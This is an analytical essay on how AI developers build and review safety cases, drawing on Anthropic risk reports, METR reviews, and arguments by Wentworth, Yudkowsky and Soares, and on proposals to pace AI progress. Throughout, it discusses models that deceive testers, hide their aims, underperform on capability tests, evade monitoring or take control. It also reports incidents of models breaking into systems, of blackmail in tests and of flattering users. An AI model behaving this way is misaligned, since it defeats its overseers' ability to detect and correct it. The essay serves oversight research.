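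Srivastava does not claim that R-BED leads to better decisions. Most of its parts are established practice, but three are new and untested. The first is the rule for voiding evidence in proportion to the size of a change. The second is the "authority envelope", a way of evaluating whether an agent stays within its permitted powers over a whole task. The third is a set of rules for deciding how closely to monitor different risks. The only worked example uses invented data, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

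A weakness of the voiding rule is that somebody has to list the dependencies correctly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a dependency that failed. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. Thousands of hours of red-teaming can show that a filter is hard to beat, but they provide no evidence about conversations that never pass through it. A safety case that relied on the filter would also need a claim that it was running everywhere it should, and a regular test of that claim.

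### How Anthropic argues from earlier models to new ones

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses a structure much like a safety case for its section on misaligned models. The third of its eight claims is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious fault in their aims that affects their behaviour generally and that nobody has found. Four narrower claims support it:

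- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such a fault unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The company's alignment tests make it unlikely that such a fault is present.

Anthropic uses these pieces of evidence together to support its judgement of "very unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are largely independent, but a model that recognised tests and hid its aims could distort both the alignment tests and the company's experience with earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long failure-free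 test raises confidence by less than people might expect, even when nothing is trying to deceive the testers.

The first of the four claims carries results over from one model to the next, so it depends on how similar the models are. One of the main models in the report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. The record is also weaker evidence about unknown faults than about known ones, because it shows only that nobody noticed such a fault in the earlier models, and a well-hidden fault would also have gone unnoticed.

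Anthropic's pilot report, published a year earlier, dealt with this problem more explicitly. It mainly assessed Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats the extension to future models as a separate part of Anthropic's argument. Conditions written in advance are more useful than a judgement of similarity made after training a new model, because they leave the company less room to decide that the model is similar enough.

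Anthropic also corrects its reports after publication. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April. Three days later, the company clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The correction reduced what the evidence could support. Anthropic published it in a list of changes, so readers could see which part of the argument was weaker than they had thought.

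In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had at first doubted the value of these reports, credited the company with disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. The evidence changed again on 9 September, less than four weeks after the report, when Anthropic published its revised account of those incidents. A new Risk Report is due only every three to six months, so a safety case also needs rules for revising a claim as soon as the evidence for it changes.

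### What METR's reviews add

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can examine whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they cannot establish whether that evidence is accurate or complete.

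METR had much better access when it reviewed the report's section on automated research, published in November, and saw a private version of the report and extensive other data from inside the company. Its two main findings were that the risk was low and that the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These are compatible because such a threshold is meant to come before serious danger. The disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold still matters, since crossing it is supposed to mean that the company's old evidence is no longer enough.

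In its earlier review, of the February report, METR criticised the report's evidence but accepted its conclusion about automated research because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. This is a legitimate way to update a safety case, and the new evidence could be better than anything available before release. But it could not have justified the release, because nobody had it at the time.

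Wider access may let reviewers find such gaps sooner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. But reviewers with access can still be unsure how to weigh the evidence. In its assessment of Anthropic's pace of research, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

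The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks auditing will remain difficult until companies make claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Anthropic's numbered claims partly provide what Cotra wants, because a critic can challenge one and trace which conclusions depend on it.

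## Failures that cannot be corrected on the next round

Every safety case leaves some uncertainty, and developers expect to handle much of it by correcting failures later. To do that, they have to notice a failure and find its cause. The failure also has to leave people able to respond. And developers have to fix the fault before a more capable model with the same fault causes a worse failure.

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users met all four conditions. Users complained within days, the company identified a plausible cause, and it could still restore the old version. Most faults in chatbots probably meet these conditions too, but people disagree about whether the most serious failures of future systems will meet them.

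### Failures that nobody notices

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, lists ways that trial and error can fail. It argues that if people can see and fix problems with AI one after another, humanity probably survives, so researchers who want to prevent extinction should work on the cases where that process fails. This is a reason to study such cases, but not evidence that they are likely. Whether trial and error works is also a matter of degree, since researchers can sometimes turn a problem that looks untestable into one they can test on small examples.

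Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also learn to let the software fail silently. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as many problems as before, and eventually more. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model trains on their judgements, has the same effect. It removes the faults people can see and favours the ones they systematically overlook. A company that notices early signs of a serious problem might therefore train away the signs without fixing the problem.

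Anthropic's training on cases like its blackmail test and OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on user ratings both fit this pattern. But people found both faults through signals the training had not optimised, namely a separate audit and public complaints. Wentworth's argument is therefore most worrying for a developer that trains on every signal it has. Wentworth calls training on human feedback "uniquely terrible" for this reason. That seems too strong, because training against any imperfect detector carries the same risk.

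A second problem is not knowing what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, its owner publishes the plans, and the world gets clean power. The owner never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and the AI had no reason to mention it. Repeated tests of how well the generator produced power would all have gone well.

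Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but whose harm to people appeared only after decades of large-scale use. More rounds of testing do not help with this kind of harm if each round ends before the harm begins. A staged release that widens access over a few weeks has the same limitation. Wentworth accepts that anything killing large numbers of people would be more obvious than lead was. The concern is that a slow, unnoticed change, such as people becoming more aggressive or less able to think, could make a later disaster possible.

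### Failures that nobody can explain

Developers could ask an AI which dangers they have missed, but they would then have to judge its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord does not know enough to tell which adviser is right, even if he hears them argue. He could try the procedure himself, but he would be handling explosives on the instructions of someone he has no reason to trust.

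The same difficulty affects the choice of human experts. People who know little about software struggle to tell a good engineer from a bad one, so they may not realise they have hired the wrong person to explain a failure. AI companies have an advantage over the lord because they can rerun a model under changed conditions and compare the results. Even so, Anthropic needed weeks of such experiments to correct its first account of the 2026 testing incidents, even though people could still read the reasoning of the models involved.

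Wentworth's most general example comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and see which work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice has no such measure of success. Wentworth considers this the central reason trial and error is unlikely to be enough for alignment, since working out what people want from AI is part of the problem. The argument applies well to a chatbot's influence on its users' beliefs, but much less to a model that breaks into a company's computers, because nearly everyone agrees that this is a failure and testers can count how often it happens.

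### A test that comes only once

Wentworth also considers the objection that humanity has survived even though companies constantly give their staff reasons to hide problems and often discover those problems only after a disaster. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology. A far more capable AI might leave no one able to learn from the disaster.

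Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute build on this idea in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can run as many tests as they like on systems too weak to take control away from people, but at some point a system will be strong enough to succeed if it tries. Nobody can observe what such a system does with a real opportunity until it has one, and if it takes control, developers cannot try again. The methods for making it safe therefore have to work the first time, in conditions that differ from those of every earlier test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

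This argument does not require a sudden jump in ability. Even if progress is smooth, some system will be the first that could take control. A sudden jump would make things worse by giving developers less warning that such a system was near. Developers can still make many attempts at alignment research on weaker systems, but there is disagreement over how much they can learn from the results about the first system that could take control.

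Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, though not necessarily fatal, because the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI says that developers considering such a release for increasingly capable models should examine how a malicious person could modify the models, including by further training.

### Learning from weaker systems

OpenAI makes the opposing case because it expects the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one, and that release also gives society time to adapt. If AGI instead arrived in a single leap, OpenAI argues, developers could only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. The company thinks these different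 views of progress explain why some people in the field saw ChatGPT as a setback for safety and others saw it as a chance to learn.

On this view, a developer that withholds a model also loses evidence about it. After the failures of its long-running model in 2026, OpenAI wrote, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". If so, tests cannot prove a model safe, however long a developer waits to release it. But only a limited group of staff was using that model, so the episode supports monitored use more than general release. OpenAI's own options for riskier systems include limiting them to trusted users, or keeping an AI in-house and releasing only the tools and technologies it develops.

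Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little for alignment, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying those models to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models, he argues, are similar enough to dangerous ones to teach useful lessons. This supports OpenAI's claim that weaker systems can be informative, but implies that they must be similar enough to the stronger ones.

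OpenAI has also qualified its own argument, calling insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further, warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They come close to conceding that continuous learning has a limit, although they think people can choose to stay within it.

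A long run of well-behaved models would not settle the argument, because both sides expect weak systems to be manageable. OpenAI's case would be better supported if serious failures appeared first in a mild form, or if repairs developed on one model still worked, unchanged, on a much more capable one. Accurate forecasts would also support it, especially if they held across a large jump in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares's case would be stronger if dangerous behaviour appeared with no milder version in earlier models, if a safeguard failed abruptly after working for several generations, or if models behaved worse as their opportunities to escape control became more realistic.

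The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour were usually fairly close, but the one for calculator hacking was badly wrong. The automated researchers' repairs carried over to larger models, but the increase in size was small compared with the differences Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. The 2026 testing incidents were survivable warnings of the kind OpenAI predicts, but Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated anything so severe. As far as anyone knows, none of these models could have taken control away from people, so all the evidence comes from before the point that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about.

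### When a deceptive model would produce the same report

After Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, one critic asked whether the document would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive. Anthropic had tested many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. A process that continues until a model passes can end with a passing model whether or not that model is safe. The model may behave well only in situations like the tests, or it may know about the tests and hide its aims.

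The objection is easiest to assess as a question of probability. Let D mean that the model is deceptive and R that testers write a reassuring report. Bayes' rule then gives

P(D | R) / P(not D | R) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(R | D) / P(R | not D)].

The last ratio compares how often deceptive and honest models would get such a report. If both would always get one, the ratio is 1 and the report is no evidence either way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive before it is tested, and that an honest model always passes.

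| Chance that a deceptive model would pass | Chance of deception after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 0.1% |

Longer reports help only if they describe tests that a deceptive model would be likely to fail. Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment largely accepted this. They replied that the assessment was never meant as a safety case, and that the company had judged Opus 4 safe to release because the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

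If testers can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that is strong evidence of safety because it does not depend on the model's motives. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so testers can train it on similar tasks and see whether it improves. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. This evidence becomes outdated as models improve, however, and by August 2026 Anthropic was giving much more weight to arguments about its models' aims.

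The staff also cited earlier checkpoints as evidence against deception in Opus 4. A model presumably has to start deceiving people before it becomes good at it, so a deceptive Opus 4 would probably have been detectable at some stage of training. This evidence is moderately strong if the model develops slowly. It is weaker if the ability to deceive improves quickly between checkpoints, or if the developer has trained away each sign of deception without finding its cause.

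A model's written reasoning used to be another good source of evidence, because a model that schemed would probably have had to write down some of its plan. This evidence has become less reliable now that models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Examining a model's internal activity avoids this problem, but researchers still have to show that their tools would detect the kind of deception that worries them.

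The most important figure in the table is the chance that a deceptive model would pass. Researchers can measure it by training some models to have hidden aims and asking auditors, who are not told which models these are, to find them. If the auditors find eight of ten, a deceptive model of that type has about a 20 per cent chance of passing, although a sample of ten leaves a wide margin of error. The main weakness of this method is that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. That is a good reason for the caution in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which judged that experience with deliberately misaligned models made an undetected serious fault only "somewhat unlikely".

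The objection therefore holds for a report that contains only behavioural tests. It is weaker against a report that also includes evidence that the model is unable to cause the harm in question and blind trials of the auditors, as long as a single deceptive model could not defeat all three.

### Repairs that arrive in time

A failure that people notice, survive and understand can still recur on a larger scale if models improve faster than developers can repair them. Let d be the time it takes to detect a failure, c the time to find its cause, and r the time to repair the model and retest it. If models gain g points of ability a year, and a gain of s points would make the same fault much more dangerous, the repair arrives in time only if

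d + c + r < s/g.

Suppose detection takes one month, finding the cause takes two, and repair and retesting take another two. If the fault would become dangerous once models gain 7 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models gain 14 points a year, the developer has six months and finishes one month early. If the pace doubles, as METR estimates it roughly has at Anthropic, the developer has three months and finishes two months late. The real value of s is unknown, so this example shows only how a cycle that used to be fast enough can become too slow.

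A developer can respond by shortening its rounds. Automated red-teaming and repair reduce r, and perhaps c. But d can be hard to reduce when harm takes time to appear. For example, Anthropic took roughly half a year to discover a January 2026 break-in by its models. Alternatively, the developer can make models improve more slowly or in smaller steps.

An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but it worried Amodei. In September 2026, Amodei feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This estimate is one executive's judgement, but if it is right, developers have at most a year to find and fix the causes of such behaviour.

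### Proposals to slow the steps

Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, like METR's staff at Anthropic, who could check whether it keeps its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time for alignment work.

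*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still opposes a complete halt, on the grounds that it would be infeasible and would delay AI's benefits, and does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

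The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the legislation but doubts the strategy behind it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei simply asserts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices, but leading also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI. If even the best practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them isn't worth encouraging that race. The disagreement is about the four conditions, since extra time helps only if developers can notice and survive the failures that matter.

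OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman (30 November), proposes limits on how far the ability of a superintelligence may exceed that of people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, because a threshold that requires proof of safeguards could stop a developer for a long time. But the effect depends on who judges the proof, and any such proof has to address the possibility that the model is deceptive.

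### How to measure a step

Companies cannot agree on a limit without a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N word fragments, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came i-th, then

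perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in four has a better perplexity of 4. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the pretraining loss, so the two measures rank models identically. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors judge the company's position.

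Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), researchers at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, examine a simple version of the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Companies would train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. The researchers think this would be good but less good than some alternatives. One difficulty is that a company could make a capable model look worse than it is. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some correct fragments. Auditors would easily spot that, but there may be subtler versions, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

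Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that companies make but do not use. Under a limit on perplexity, researchers could keep discovering better training methods, and a company could apply them all at once if the limit were relaxed or the company broke it. This matters for evaluation because a limit meant to keep steps small could lead to one large step instead of several small ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because the delay has value even if faster progress follows, and relaxing it gradually might avoid the jump. They would also prefer to restrict the search for better pretraining methods, and they want a reasonable third party to enforce the rules.

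Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give examples from OpenAI's models.

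| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, but a limit based on loss alone would not have counted it.

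Kaplan also objects that companies could easily make their loss look worse, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow one kind of progress while making failures more likely. Larsen and colleagues see the gap for reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one. They think reinforcement learning and other post-training might already be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers.

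Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These correspond quite closely to the conditions for learning from failure. Overall ability affects whether people would survive a failure, the ability to evade monitoring affects whether they would notice it, and faster research leaves less time for repairs. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the hardest to measure, because a model that has it might also hide it from the test.
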